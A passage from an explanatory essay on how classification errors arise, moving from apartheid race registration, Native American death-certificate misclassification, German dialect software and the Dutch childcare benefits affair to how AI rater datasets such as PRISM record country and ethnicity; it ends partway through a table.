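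Even under this pressure, the official categories did not automatically become groups. In the 1970s, the Black Consciousness movement sought to unite African, Asian and coloured people against the state that had separated them. A survey published in 1975 found that most coloured respondents disapproved of passing as white, mainly out of loyalty to other coloured people. Studies twenty years earlier had also found disapproval, but mainly because passing harmed families. The solidarity that Brubaker calls groupness had apparently changed in those twenty years, although the category hardly had.

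Wrong entries in such a system are difficult to count, because an entry can be wrong only if there is a correct one. By descent, one of the twins must have had the wrong label, but the board at first ruled out descent as the deciding test. The cases most clearly show that a category was missing, since the law provided for people between its classes only by putting them in the leftover class. Parliament repealed the Act in 1991, according to *Population Registration Act, No. 30*.

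### Deaths that disappear from a group

Researchers can measure errors on American death certificates more exactly, because many of the dead had earlier told the census authorities their race. Funeral directors normally fill in the race of the deceased and are supposed to ask the family. *Challenges with misclassification of American Indian/Alaska Native race and Hispanic ethnicity*, a study of workplace deaths in North Carolina, reports that some instead infer race from skin, hair, clothing, tattoos or conversation with relatives, and that a Spanish-sounding surname can lead them to record a Native American as Hispanic and white. In informal discussions, funeral directors in the state suggested that they recorded Native identity only if there was an obvious sign of tribal membership.

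*Life Expectancy of American Indian and Alaska Native Persons* (2025) linked 4.1 million people's answers to the 2008 American Community Survey with death records up to 2019. Of those who had identified only as American Indian or Alaska Native and later died, 59.0% had that race on their death certificates. Among all the deceased who had chosen it, alone or with another race, the figure was 39.8%.

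Errors in the other direction hide some of the misclassification. For every 100 deaths of people who had identified only as Native, the certificates show about 79 Native deaths, which the study reports as a ratio of 1.26 (100 divided by 79). Only 59 of those 79 were among the original 100. The other 20 or so must be people who had described themselves differently in the survey. Comparing only the totals would therefore show 21 missing deaths, although 41 of the original 100 people were not recorded as Native.

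The losses matter because a death rate combines two sources:

death rate = deaths recorded in the group ÷ people living in the group

People report their own race on the census, but a funeral director records it on the death certificate. Someone counted in the Native population may therefore be left out of the count of Native deaths, which lowers the recorded mortality rate. In the official data, age-adjusted mortality among Native people was 1,067 per 100,000, 5% above the national average. In the linked data it was 1,420, or 42% above. Dividing 1,420 by 1.26 to account for the net loss of deaths gives 1,127, so this loss appears to explain most of the difference, though the two datasets don't match in every respect.

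Life expectancy was 72.7 years for people who had identified as Native and 79.2 for the country as a whole. This 6.5-year gap is 2.9 times as large as the one in unadjusted official statistics, which implies an official gap of a little over two years. A health department that relied on death certificates alone would therefore have greatly underestimated the gap. It also widened during the study, from 4.1 years in 2008–2010 to 8.0 in 2017–2019.

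Death certificates most often omitted Native race when the person died of heart disease or cancer, and less often when the cause was violence, drugs or alcohol. The official figures therefore overstate the share of Native deaths due to violence, drugs and alcohol. Stereotypes may influence what funeral directors write, but so may the region or the age of the deceased, and the pattern alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

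Other estimates of the error vary widely. A study by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put it at 34% for non-Hispanic Native people, according to The Journalist's Resource's summary in *Native Americans have higher death rates, lower life expectancy*. *Colorectal Cancer Incidence and Mortality Disparities in New Mexico* cites a rate below 4% in New Mexico, where almost all Native Americans live in counties served by the Indian Health Service. *Improving quality of mortality estimates among non-Hispanic American Indian and Alaska Native* (2026) matched deaths in 2020 with the service's patient register and found some of the worst misclassification in the Southern Plains and on the Pacific Coast. A single national correction would therefore be too large for some regions and too small for others.

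The studies also differ in what they treat as a person's correct classification. Some use a patient register, which lists people who have enrolled for care, while others use a survey, which records the category people chose on a particular day. *Misracialization of Indigenous people in population health and mortality studies*, a review of such research, found that linking records was the most common remedy in American studies. Other studies limited their analysis to certain regions or excluded Native people who were also Hispanic. These restrictions can reduce error, but the resulting figures cover fewer of the people concerned.

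If self-identification is the standard, the certificate is wrong when it records a Native woman as white. According to the North Carolina study, statisticians often combine Native people with other small groups under "other". The resulting data have no Native category, even if the certificate was right.

### Speech as evidence of origin

Many asylum seekers have no passport, so governments have looked to their speech for evidence of where they come from. The Language and National Origin Group's *Guidelines for the Use of Language Analysis* (2004), which an international group of linguists signed, state that speech reflects socialisation, meaning the communities in which a person learned to live and talk. This often coincides with nationality, but nationality is a legal status with no necessary connection to language. A linguist who recognises a dialect has identified a region and perhaps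 a community, and governments still have to work out nationality from that and other evidence.

Hazaras in Afghanistan and Pakistan speak the same variety of Dari, so a recording may not show which country a speaker grew up in. Multilingual families mix their languages, often without noticing, and people adapt their speech to an interviewer or interpreter. Speech can also change in the years between leaving home and the interview. The linguists advised that only qualified specialists should do this work, that they should be free to say when they cannot tell from a recording, and that they should use terms like "likely" or "highly unlikely" instead of percentages.

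Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used dialect software since 2017. The office's instructions for asylum procedures, the *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, provide for a speech sample when an applicant has no valid passport or staff doubt the stated origin. The applicant describes a picture over the telephone for two or three minutes. Juliane Beck explains in *Where Are You Really From?* (2026), on the legal site Verfassungsblog, that the software compares the sound of the speech, its phonemes and its syntax with stored models of each dialect. It then reports probabilities, such as 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. Staff compare these results with where people speak the dialect and what the applicant has told them.

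*Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, the German government's August 2022 reply to a parliamentary question, gives the most detailed figures. The Federal Office for Migration and Refugees used its dialect recognition software 15,052 times in 2021. In tests, the software identified the right Arabic dialect about 80% of the time until 2020 and about 85% after further training. The rates were lower for the newly added languages, at 73% for Dari and Persian and 78% for Pashto. The office stopped using the software for Pashto in April 2023.

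Among first-time applicants without a passport, the share whose stated origin the software's report did not support varied greatly by nationality:

| Nationality | 2020 | 2021 | First half of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 21.3% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| Syria | 27.0% | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| Morocco | 10.9% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Egypt | 18.2% | 33.3% | 40.6% |
| Sudan | 36.0% | 46.2% | 70.6% |
| Yemen | Too few cases | 8.7% | 72.2% |

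Some applicants do give a false origin, so these figures are not error rates. The figures for the smaller nationalities may also rest on very few people. For example, 13 of 18 Yemenis and 12 of 17 Sudanese would produce exactly the percentages for 2022. Still, it is hard to believe that false claims among Yemenis increased eightfold within a year. The software had models for Iraqi, Maghrebi, Levantine, Gulf and Egyptian Arabic. Linguists commonly treat Sudanese and Yemeni Arabic as separate varieties, so the software had no category for many speakers from these countries and had to assign them to the nearest one it had.

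Even for the dialects the software was built to recognise, a success rate of 85% can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants state their origin truthfully and 100 do not. If the software is right about 85% of each group, it casts doubt on 135 truthful applicants and correctly identifies 85 of the others. Of these 220 unsupportive reports, 61% would concern people who told the truth. Unsupportive reports would make up 22% of the total, which is close to the real share for 2021, though other mixtures of honesty and error would give the same share.

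Using dialect as a proxy for nationality would cause errors even if software detected dialects perfectly. In *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, Mrkaja (2025) introduces Mahmoud, a Syrian social worker who had lived elsewhere for five years before he reached Germany in 2019. Living elsewhere that long can change a person's speech without changing their nationality. If the software correctly detected the influence of another dialect in such a case, an official could still wrongly infer that the applicant was not Syrian.

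The government responds to such objections by saying that the reports are only indications and prove nothing. Applicants can respond at their hearing, and in exceptional cases the office can commission a separate linguistic report. Beck doubts that this is enough. Dialect is often the only evidence of origin apart from the applicant's own account, and the office could not tell her precisely how much weight staff give to it. Applicants cannot examine how the software reached its result. A technical university in Nuremberg evaluated the system in 2024, but as of June 2026 the office had not published the findings.

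### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, a label that was usually true helped direct suspicion at people. The Dutch tax administration pays working parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and later checks whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and an official reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that this official received no explanation for the high scores.

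The Dutch Data Protection Authority published the findings of its investigation in July 2020. From March 2016 to October 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The tax administration defended the indicator by saying that foreign nationals must live in the country lawfully to qualify. The authority replied that the administration did not need nationality for this purpose, and found its use discriminatory. Officials had also used nationality in searches for organised fraud. In one case, a suspicion about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led them to request data on all applicants with that nationality.

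The recorded nationality was correct for most of these people. The proxy error was treating it as a sign of likely fraud. The authority also found that in May 2018 the administration still held data on a second nationality for about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, although municipal registers had stopped recording this in 2014. Someone who gave up a second nationality after 2014 could therefore still be listed with it.

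Selective checks can make nationality look like a better predictor of mistakes than it is. Suppose 5% of applications contain a mistake, whoever submits them. If officials check 200 Dutch applicants and 1,000 foreign ones, they will find about 10 mistakes among the Dutch applicants and 50 among the foreign ones. The rate per check is the same, but the list of discovered mistakes contains five times as many foreign applicants as Dutch ones. A model trained only on that list may direct officials to check foreign applicants again.

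Selection could be ruinous for the parents. Officials stopped payments and demanded back a year's benefit, sometimes more, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Many parents owed tens of thousands of euros, and families lost homes and jobs. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. A year later the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

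Tens of thousands of parents have since received compensation. Nationality was one of many indicators that made parents more likely to come under review. The harm also came from a rule that took away a parent's entire benefit over a small mistake, which ruined families with only Dutch nationality too.

### What carries over to AI datasets

The death certificates are the closest parallel to a dataset of raters. Nobody intended to deprive Native Americans of anything, but the death rates reported for them were wrong because one source labelled the living and another labelled the dead. Training a model on a platform's raters and testing it against survey respondents carries a similar risk. If funeral directors recognise only the most visible members of a group, the people recorded under its label are also not typical of it. Something similar could happen when software or a researcher guesses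 a rater's background from a name or a way of writing, though the size of the effect on death rates can't be used to estimate the effect on preferences.

Errors are hard to correct in both settings. The dead cannot object, and their relatives may never read the line about race. Raters can usually edit their platform profiles, but this does not change the copies of a dataset that developers have already downloaded. If an analyst derived the label, the rater may not know that it exists. If a platform had recorded Kavitha as Indian because she speaks Tamil, she would have had no hearing at which to say that she was born in Sri Lanka. People classified under apartheid, who needed a way to appeal far more, could at least go to a board and a court.

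A wrong label in a dataset usually does less harm to the person labelled than a wrong government classification. Sandra Laing's classification decided where she could go to school. A rater listed under the wrong country may miss a paid study or get into one by mistake, but rarely loses a right. Most of the harm falls on other people, such as users in India whose model was trained on ratings from someone who never lived there. Raters also have little to gain from an appeal, so dataset errors leave fewer records than government errors do. PRISM found its 179 conflicting country entries only because it asked a question that the platform had already asked.

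A looping effect is also less likely, at least among raters, because most never learn which regional or cultural group an analyst has put them in and so can't adapt to it. Coloured South Africans changed their language and their neighbourhood because they knew the criteria and stood to gain a lot from meeting them.

Brubaker objects to anyone treating a category as a collective actor, so his objection applies here without an analogy to government. PRISM's ranking of models for Africa averages the scores of 118 people born there. The ranking accurately describes those scores, but it doesn't show that "Africans" prefer one model to another, or that the 118 people agreed with each other.

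## Assigning a country to a rater

Before a dataset lists a rater's country as "Germany", the rater fills in a profile, a platform uses that profile to admit her to a study, and an analyst chooses which of her recorded countries to use. The entry may be false because she made a mistake, moved away or lied. Even if it is true, a different choice of attribute might have given another country, as it did for Kavitha.

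### From platform profile to recorded country

On Prolific, the platform that supplied PRISM's participants, a country label typically goes through five steps:

1. A person opens an account and fills in a profile, which includes country of birth, nationality and country of residence.
2. A researcher sets screening filters, and the platform offers the study only to people whose profiles match.
3. The researcher may ask about country again in the study's own survey.
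4. If the two answers differ, the researcher decides whether to keep the person and which answer to trust.
5. The researcher publishes one or more of the answers, and an analyst picks one as the rater's country.

Prolific also checks identity. *Are You a Real Software Engineer?* (2024) reports that people had to submit a copy of their passport to open an account, but warns that the information they provide remains unreliable. A passport can confirm a name, a nationality and usually a place of birth, but not where the holder lives now.

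PRISM's filter for people living in their country of birth reduced the pool of fluent English speakers by about 10%, from 111,572 to 100,585, but the effect varied greatly by place. Kirk and colleagues' figures imply a loss of 4% in Poland and 5% in the United States, but 27% in Germany, 49% in Switzerland and 84% in Asia, where only 32 of 196 people remained.

Kirk and colleagues kept the 179 participants whose survey answers conflicted with the filter. They mention outdated or incorrect profiles as a possible reason why some participants came from countries without a recruitment study. Their counts suggest that most of the conflicts concerned country of birth, because in each of the 33 recruitment studies, the number of people accepted differs by at most two from the number who reported living in that place. Individual errors could cancel out in these totals, but widespread errors in residence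 would probably have produced larger differences.

A country of birth can't go out of date unless borders change, so some of these profiles may have been wrong from the start. Alternatively, the filter may not have worked in every study. At least 93 of the 179 lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, where PRISM used its census-matched samples.

These conflicts affect PRISM's regional results, which use country of birth. PRISM's "Asia" group has 60 participants born in Asia (not counting the Middle East), but only 18 participants in the dataset said they lived there, all in Japan or South Korea. Despite the filter, at least 41 of the 60 lived outside the region, even allowing for one participant who gave no country of residence. Of the 118 participants born in Africa, at least 29 lived on another continent.

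### False locations

Some people have a reason to lie about where they are, because a study may admit only residents of one country or pay them more. For *CuBEs*, a test of how chatbots behave in different cultural settings, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) paid annotators the platform's standard rate for their location, which was $5 an hour in India, $7 in Nigeria, $13 in the United States and $15 in Germany and Canada. There is no sign that their annotators lied, but a person in India who successfully claimed to be in Canada would have earned three times as much. PRISM's participants all earned £9 an hour, which removes the pay motive, though people might still lie to get into the study.

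The best-known case involves Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In 2018, researchers noticed that many answers to surveys meant for Americans came from foreign network addresses or from virtual private servers, rented remote computers that hide where the user is. The Monkey Cage's *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research about everything* (2018) put the share at almost 25% in a study from that September. Some of these people may have been Americans who were travelling or protecting their privacy. But in two further surveys with 2,010 respondents, people who used such servers failed more attention and quality checks than any other group, including those who answered openly from a foreign address.

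Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, re-examined 38 studies and found that this kind of fraud had existed for some time but had recently increased. The 25% figure includes innocent users and misses anyone who successfully hid a foreign connection, so it is not an error rate for location.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem depends heavily on the platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same short survey on MTurk and Prolific, with about 50 participants on each, all required to be in the United States. On MTurk, 40.8% of participants came from closely related network addresses, compared with none on Prolific. This may mean that a group coordinated its answers, but it doesn't show which country the group was in. The study also flagged 83.7% of the MTurk participants as using language models to answer, compared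 with 8% on Prolific. If a model wrote a rater's answers, we can't use even a correct country label to infer whose judgment they reflect.

Fraudulent accounts can also pass a check of identity documents. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes online groups that trade in accounts at Prolific and at companies that hire people to train AI models, such as Outlier and CrowdGen. These companies typically link an account to a local telephone number, an address, an identity document and a tax number. In one case AlgorithmWatch followed, a man with a Kenyan number was looking for someone in Spain to open an Outlier account for him. He wanted to use that person's details and a residential proxy, which would make his connection appear to come from a home in Spain.

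In such a scheme, the passport, address and network connection would all indicate Spain even if the rater were in Kenya. Comparing the profile with a survey answer would not expose the mismatch, because the buyer knows what the profile says and can give the same answer. AlgorithmWatch shows that the trade exists but does not show how many ratings come from bought accounts.

### What the datasets record

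Datasets would differ in which country they record for a rater even if every entry were true. Of the eight safety datasets that Saakyan and colleagues compared, only two record a rater's country of birth, nationality and country of residence. The table gives the number of raters in their analysis and the number of countries under each attribute.

| Dataset | What raters judge | Raters | Birth | Nationality | Residence | Longest residence |
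|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Chatbot conversations | 1,303 | 69 | – | 34 | – |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 119 | – | – | 2 | – |
| DIVE | Generated images | 636 | 50 | 40 | 2 | – |
| CulturalFrames | Generated images | 379 | 10 | 10 | 22 | 10 |
| D3 | Offensive text | 4,309 | – | – | 21 | – |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | – | – | 11 | 16 |
| CREHate | Hate speech | 1,039 | – | 5 | – | – |
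| Severity | Harmful topics | 1,416 | – | – | 8 | – |

The choice of attribute can change how diverse a dataset looks. DIVE's raters were born in 50 countries but live in two, the United Kingdom and the United States. In CulturalFrames, each rater's country of birth, nationality and longest residence are the same, which gives 10 countries, but the raters now live in 22. Labeling them by current residence would assign some raters who have moved abroad to countries the dataset was not designed to cover.

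Analysts also lose raters whose country entry is missing or expired. Some DIVE raters have "DATA_EXPIRED" as their country of birth, apparently because the platform no longer treated their profile answer as current. Saakyan and colleagues dropped these raters, along with those whose country of birth fell outside the study's country groups. The full PRISM dataset has 11 participants in the latter category, born in Sri Lanka, Afghanistan, Jamaica and seven other countries. Kavitha would have been dropped for this reason, although an analyst who used country of residence could have kept her under France.

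The datasets also differ in who rates what, which affects how much researchers can learn from a country label. In D3, CREHate, DICES-990 and Severity, people from different countries rated the same items. In CulturalFrames, raters from each country judged their own set of images, and in PRISM each participant scored only their own conversations. None of the eight studies balanced raters by both cultural background and demographic traits.

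### Which country predicts ratings best

When a dataset offers several attributes, Saakyan and colleagues prefer country of birth or longest residence to current residence, because recent immigrants may not yet have adapted to their new country's culture. They also prefer country of birth to nationality, because people with several nationalities may report whichever earns the highest pay. They recommend these proxies only for datasets that lack raters' own cultural identification or answers to a values survey.

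Kennedy and colleagues, cited for the point about pay, studied hidden locations rather than dual nationality. Raters have this incentive wherever pay depends on country, as it did in *CuBEs*, but how often they act on it is unknown.

Saakyan and colleagues then checked their ranking against three datasets. They assigned each rater's country to a cultural zone and measured how much the zone helped a statistical model to predict that rater's safety ratings. They repeated this with different attributes and compared the results using the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

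AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data, and ln L, the log-likelihood, is higher when the model fits the data better. A lower AIC is better. Adding a variable nearly always improves the fit, so the 2k term penalises each extra quantity.

In PRISM, the model without country information estimates 9 quantities and has a log-likelihood of −29,743.9, so its AIC is 18 + 59,487.8 = 59,505.8. Zones based on birth add 7 quantities, which raises the AIC by 14 points, but the better fit lowers it by about 21, a net improvement of about 7 points.

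| Dataset | Attribute | AIC | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | None | 59,505.8 | – |
| PRISM | Birth | 59,498.5 | 0.003 |
| PRISM | Residence | 59,501.6 | 0.013 |
| PRISM | Birth and residence combined | 59,517.4 | 0.071 |
| DIVE | None | 84,658.1 | – |
| DIVE | Birth | 84,650.6 | 0.003 |
| DIVE | Nationality | 84,665.1 | 0.344 |
| NLPositionality | None | 5,273.4 | – |
| NLPositionality | Longest residence | 5,277.7 | 0.344 |
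| NLPositionality | Residence | 5,278.5 | 0.581 |

AIC values can be compared only within a dataset. The p-value is the probability of an improvement in fit at least this large if the attribute were unrelated to the ratings.

Country of birth is the best predictor in PRISM and DIVE. In DIVE, using nationality is worse than using no country information, because the small gain in fit does not make up for the penalty for including it. Saakyan and colleagues conclude that longest residence is the better predictor in NLPositionality, but the evidence doesn't support this. Longest residence beats current residence by only 0.8 points, and both do worse than leaving country out. Since 97% of these raters belong to one cultural zone, the dataset could hardly have shown a difference. None of the three tests compares birth with longest residence, the two proxies Saakyan and colleagues prefer.

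### Why a better fit does not settle the question

In PRISM, country of birth fits the data only slightly better than country of residence. The two models differ by 3.1 points, so the residence model has about 21% as much support as the birth model (e^(−3.1/2) ≈ 0.21), which favors birth but doesn't rule out residence. Even when raters are assigned to cultural zones by country of birth, the zones account for only 1.4% of the variation between raters.

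The comparison of fit also depends entirely on the roughly 12% of PRISM's participants who live outside their country of birth, because country of birth and country of residence give everyone else the same label. The recruitment filter should have excluded these participants. Whatever let them through may make them unlike other migrants, so the result is weak evidence about other datasets.

A country label can predict ratings for reasons unrelated to culture. PRISM's participants chose what to discuss, and Kirk and colleagues found that topics varied somewhat with people's backgrounds. If people born in one country ask about more controversial subjects, they may receive riskier answers and give lower safety scores, even if they would rate the same answer as everyone else would.

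In DIVE, country of birth may be a proxy for ethnicity. Zones based on country of birth improve the model's fit when it has no other information about the raters, but not when it already includes their age, gender and ethnicity (p = 0.581). All of these raters live in the United Kingdom or the United States, so a country of birth in Asia or Africa will often indicate ethnicity. The test shows that country of birth predicts the ratings better than nationality does, but not that it is a better measure of culture.

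Choosing the proxy with the best fit can also exaggerate the role of culture. If country has no real effect on ratings and an analyst tests two independent proxies, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one appears to matter is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. The inflation in PRISM would be smaller because country of birth and country of residence overlap heavily. Residence also improved the fit there. In DIVE, however, an analyst who had only nationality would have found no effect of culture.

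Saakyan and colleagues justify their ranking by argument and offer the tests as additional support, which is better than simply picking the proxy that scored best. But their main results use the same datasets as the tests. Adding birth-based zones to a PRISM model that already includes demographic traits improves AIC by only about 4 points. If residence-based zones did 3.1 points worse in that model too, they would improve it by less than 1 point. Analysts could avoid this problem by using half of the raters to choose a proxy and the other half to measure the effect of culture.

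### Other rules for membership

Some researchers set their own rule for who counts as a member of a culture. *JuICE* (2026), a collection of cultural errors in text written by language models, recruited 44 native speakers to represent the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Each had to have spent at least half their life in the country and be proficient in English and the country's main language. This rule excludes recent arrivals but includes people who moved there as small children, whom a rule based on birthplace would assign to another country.

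The rule counts how many years a rater has lived in a country, regardless of their age at the time. A 20-year-old who left Indonesia at 10 could qualify if her Indonesian were good enough, although she would know little first-hand about working or raising a family there. The rule also doesn't ensure that raters are typical of their country. Of the 14 annotators for Bangladesh, 13 were men, and 9 of the 10 for South Korea were women.

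*Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) studied how polite, direct or modest a reply should be in eight countries. The researchers filtered Prolific annotators by nationality, asked which culture each person knew best, and kept only those whose answer matched the nationality in their profile. The instructions then asked annotators to think of the culture they grew up in, which may differ from both. The check catches some false entries, but it also excludes people whose nationality differs from the culture they know best. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that nationality and language are only proxies for culture.

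With three annotators per country, one misclassified person can change the result. Annotators chose among five replies to each of 48 conversations, and the researchers accepted the middle of each country's answers, defined as the mean plus or minus 0.674 standard deviations. If three people choose replies 2, 2 and 3, the accepted range after rounding is 2 to 3. If the third person belongs to another culture and chooses 5, the range becomes 2 to 4, and a model that picks reply 4 counts as correct.

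Ayad and colleagues had the loosest rule, recruiting at least five people "nationally or ethnically affiliated" with each of 12 cultures. A Canadian with Egyptian grandparents might therefore represent Egypt without having lived there. The 60 annotators judged whether an AI system's behaviour in short scenarios was, for example, biased or manipulative. Agreement within each culture ranged from 0.10 for France to 0.54 for Nigeria, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The low figure for France may reflect real disagreement among French people, or the annotators may have had different ties to France that a single label conceals.

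Amara, another invented example, was born in Nigeria, moved to the Netherlands at 12 and is now 27. She has both nationalities and speaks English and Dutch. The rules place her as follows, if researchers apply them to these two countries:

| Rule | Amara's country |
|---|---|
| Country of birth | Nigeria |
| Current or longest residence | Netherlands |
| Half a lifetime, as in *JuICE* | Netherlands |
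| Stated culture matches nationality in the profile, as for Havaldar and colleagues | Either country, or excluded if the two answers differ |
| National or ethnic affiliation, as for Ayad and colleagues | Either |

At 23 she had spent more than half her life in Nigeria, so the half-lifetime rule would have excluded her from the Dutch group. She qualified for both countries on her 24th birthday and has qualified only for the Netherlands since then, though her values may have changed very little in those years.

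### Migrants, dual nationals and stateless people

Any rule that assigns each rater a single country will misclassify some migrants, and country of birth can be ambiguous even for people who have never moved. A rater born in Tallinn in 1980 may answer Estonia or the Soviet Union, depending on how she reads the question and which countries the form lists.

Recording both country of birth and country of residence preserves information about migrants, but analysts can use it only if the dataset includes enough of them. When Saakyan and colleagues combined birth and residence in PRISM, their model had to estimate 22 more parameters than the model without country information. The penalty for the extra parameters was 44 points, while the improvement in fit was only 32. PRISM has too few people who moved between any two cultural zones to estimate how their ratings differ, so this result doesn't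 show that migrants rate like everyone else.

A dual national has two true answers to a question about nationality. If the form accepts only one, the entry is correct but incomplete, and the dataset won't show the other nationality. Checking the entry against a passport won't reveal the omission, because the passport will confirm the nationality the person chose. Pay, the order of the options or the topic of the study could influence that choice. If two people with the same background choose differently, the dataset will count them as members of different populations.

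A stateless person, whom no country recognises as its national, cannot truthfully name a nationality. Many Rohingya, for example, were born in Myanmar, which denies most of them citizenship, and now live in Bangladesh as refugees. A label based on birthplace would record them as from Myanmar, and one based on residence would group them with Bangladeshis. A form that requires a nationality would force them to give a false one or abandon the survey.

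Saakyan and colleagues consider people with several nationalities when they rank the proxies, but not people with none. Stateless people may also have trouble joining a survey. If a platform checks passports and accepts no other documents, people without a passport could not open an account and would be missing from every dataset recruited there. Researchers could not count them by looking for blank or conflicting entries.

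## Sorting self-descriptions into ethnic groups

Researchers can start from an agreed list when they record a rater's country, but no such list exists for ethnicity, and the official categories in the United States, France and India hardly overlap. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues let participants describe themselves and sorted the answers into groups afterwards. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues used different categories in each of their five countries.

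### From 264 descriptions to nine groups

PRISM's survey had open questions about ethnicity and religion because Kirk and colleagues saw no obvious list that would suit participants from around the world. The answers included 264 different descriptions of ethnicity and 137 of religion. These were too many groups for most statistical analysis, so the researchers sorted them:

1. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, put each description into a category.
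2. Two of the researchers then judged each case independently. For ethnicity, they also used the answers that some participants had given to an optional question on Prolific. Descriptions and profile answers together formed 343 different combinations.
3. The two discussed their disagreements. They had agreed on 94% of the ethnicity combinations, which left 20 to discuss, and on 96% of the religious descriptions, which left 5.
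4. If a description of ethnicity was ambiguous, the profile answer decided the category. If there was no profile answer, they recorded "Prefer not to say".

The human check was added because the model made mistakes. When someone answered with a nationality, such as "american", it returned "white". Suppose 100 participants give this answer and 70 of them consider themselves white. The model would classify those 70 correctly but put the other 30, all from other groups, in the largest group.

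Under the human rule, participants who give the same answer can get different labels. Someone who writes "american" counts as Black if they chose "Black" on Prolific, but as "Prefer not to say" if they skipped that optional question. Prolific's short list also had no Hispanic or Middle Eastern option, so it can't show that an "american" participant has Mexican or Lebanese parents.

Other national terms are easier to sort. Kirk and colleagues cite the British census, which lists Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese as ethnic groups under "Asian", as an example of how nationality and ethnicity overlap. But "Indian" can be ambiguous, because some Native Americans use it for themselves. The researchers concede that some subjectivity and naivety are inevitable. They released the original descriptions, so anyone who disagrees with their groups can sort the descriptions differently.

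Religion raised a different problem because people can belong to a religion without believing in it. The annotators generally put anyone who mentioned a religion into that group, so an atheist who calls himself culturally Jewish would be grouped with Jews who pray every day. Kirk and colleagues cite research that links both belonging and believing to trust and altruism, but they do not know whether one matters more for opinions about AI.

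### Why agreement is not accuracy

The 94% measures how often two annotators agreed with each other, not how often participants would have agreed with them. If both annotators put "Turkish" under White, the case counts as an agreement even if the participant considers herself Middle Eastern. The annotators belonged to the same research team, used the same categories and saw the same profile answers, so they were likely to make some of the same mistakes. Kirk and colleagues do not mention whether the annotators could also see the model's labels. If they could, seeing the same labels may have raised their agreement further.

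The figure is also hard to interpret as a measure of consistency, because it counts combinations instead of people. "White" with a matching profile answer may cover hundreds of participants, while "Kurdish" with no profile answer may cover only one. The 20 disputed combinations therefore cover at least 20 people, and possibly many more.

Easy cases also raise the agreement percentage. "White", "white British" and "Caucasian" are different texts, but all three are easy to classify. If 250 of the 343 combinations were this easy and the annotators agreed on all of them, they agreed on only 73 of the other 93, or 78%.

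The researchers could have measured accuracy by asking participants to describe themselves and then choose one of the nine groups. The Prolific answers can't serve as an independent check because the annotators had already used them to decide difficult cases.

### When "Prefer not to say" is the default

The sorting produced these groups:

| Ethnic group in PRISM | Share | Participants |
|---|---|---|
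| White | 64.6% | 969 |
| Black / African | 8.1% | 122 |
| Hispanic / Latino | 8.1% | 122 |
| Asian | 6.3% | 95 |
| Prefer not to say | 5.7% | 86 |
| Mixed | 4.5% | 68 |
| Other | 1.1% | 17 |
| Middle Eastern / Arab | 0.9% | 14 |
| Indigenous / First Peoples | 0.5% | 8 |

The published counts add up to 1,501, one more than the number of participants, so at least one of them must be slightly off.

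The 86 people under "Prefer not to say" include some who declined to answer and may include others whose answers the annotators could not place. The label is wrong for anyone who did answer. Kirk and colleagues give a good reason for this default in the case of gender, where only three participants described themselves. They used it in unclear cases to avoid overriding a person's own identification. A separate code for "unclear" would also have avoided this, without recording people who answered as having declined.

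The default matters most for small groups. If all 86 people belonged under White, that group would grow by 9%, to 1,055, but if they all belonged under Middle Eastern / Arab, that group would grow from 14 to 100. Neither extreme is likely, but if just 14 of them belonged in the Middle Eastern group, it would appear half its true size. The default may also remove more members from some groups than from others, because people who describe themselves by nationality are more likely to end up under it than people who use a word from the list.

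PRISM has 50 participants born in the Middle East, 47 of them in Israel, but the annotators classified only 14 participants in the whole dataset as Middle Eastern or Arab, so at least 36 of the 50 are in another ethnic group. Many may have written "Jewish" or "Israeli", which fit poorly in a category that combines "Middle Eastern" with "Arab". An analyst who wants Middle Eastern opinions will therefore get mostly Israelis if they select participants by birthplace, and a largely different set of people if they select by ethnicity.

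Mixed participants can also go unreported as a separate group. Kirk and colleagues' table comparing PRISM with earlier feedback projects has no "Mixed" row, and PRISM's 11.5% under "Prefer not to say/Other" appears to include the 68 people with mixed backgrounds. The same table reports figures for the raters behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model. Their ethnic shares add up to about 116%, presumably because raters could choose more than one group. A rater with two backgrounds would be counted twice in that project, but in PRISM's column would be grouped with people who gave no answer.

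### Five countries, five meanings of ethnicity

Zhang and colleagues wanted their raters to match each country's users of generative AI. They had no figures on those users' ethnicity, so they set targets from the census or the best alternative. The recruits differed considerably from the targets, so the researchers recruited a second round and then selected a subset of raters in each country that was closer to the targets for age, gender and ethnicity.

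| Country (all raters; balanced subset) | "Ethnicity" | All raters | Balanced subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil (703; 575) | White | 56.6% | 48.3% |
| | Brown/Mixed | 34.7% | 41.0% |
| | Black | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| | Yellow | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| | Indigenous | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| | Prefer not to say | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| France (505; 225) | Non immigrant | 79.4% | 84.9% |
| | Immigrant | 20.6% | 15.1% |
| India (1,192; 775) | Indo-Aryan | 64.3% | 67.1% |
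| | Dravidian | 26.3% | 24.9% |
| | Other | 9.4% | 8.0% |
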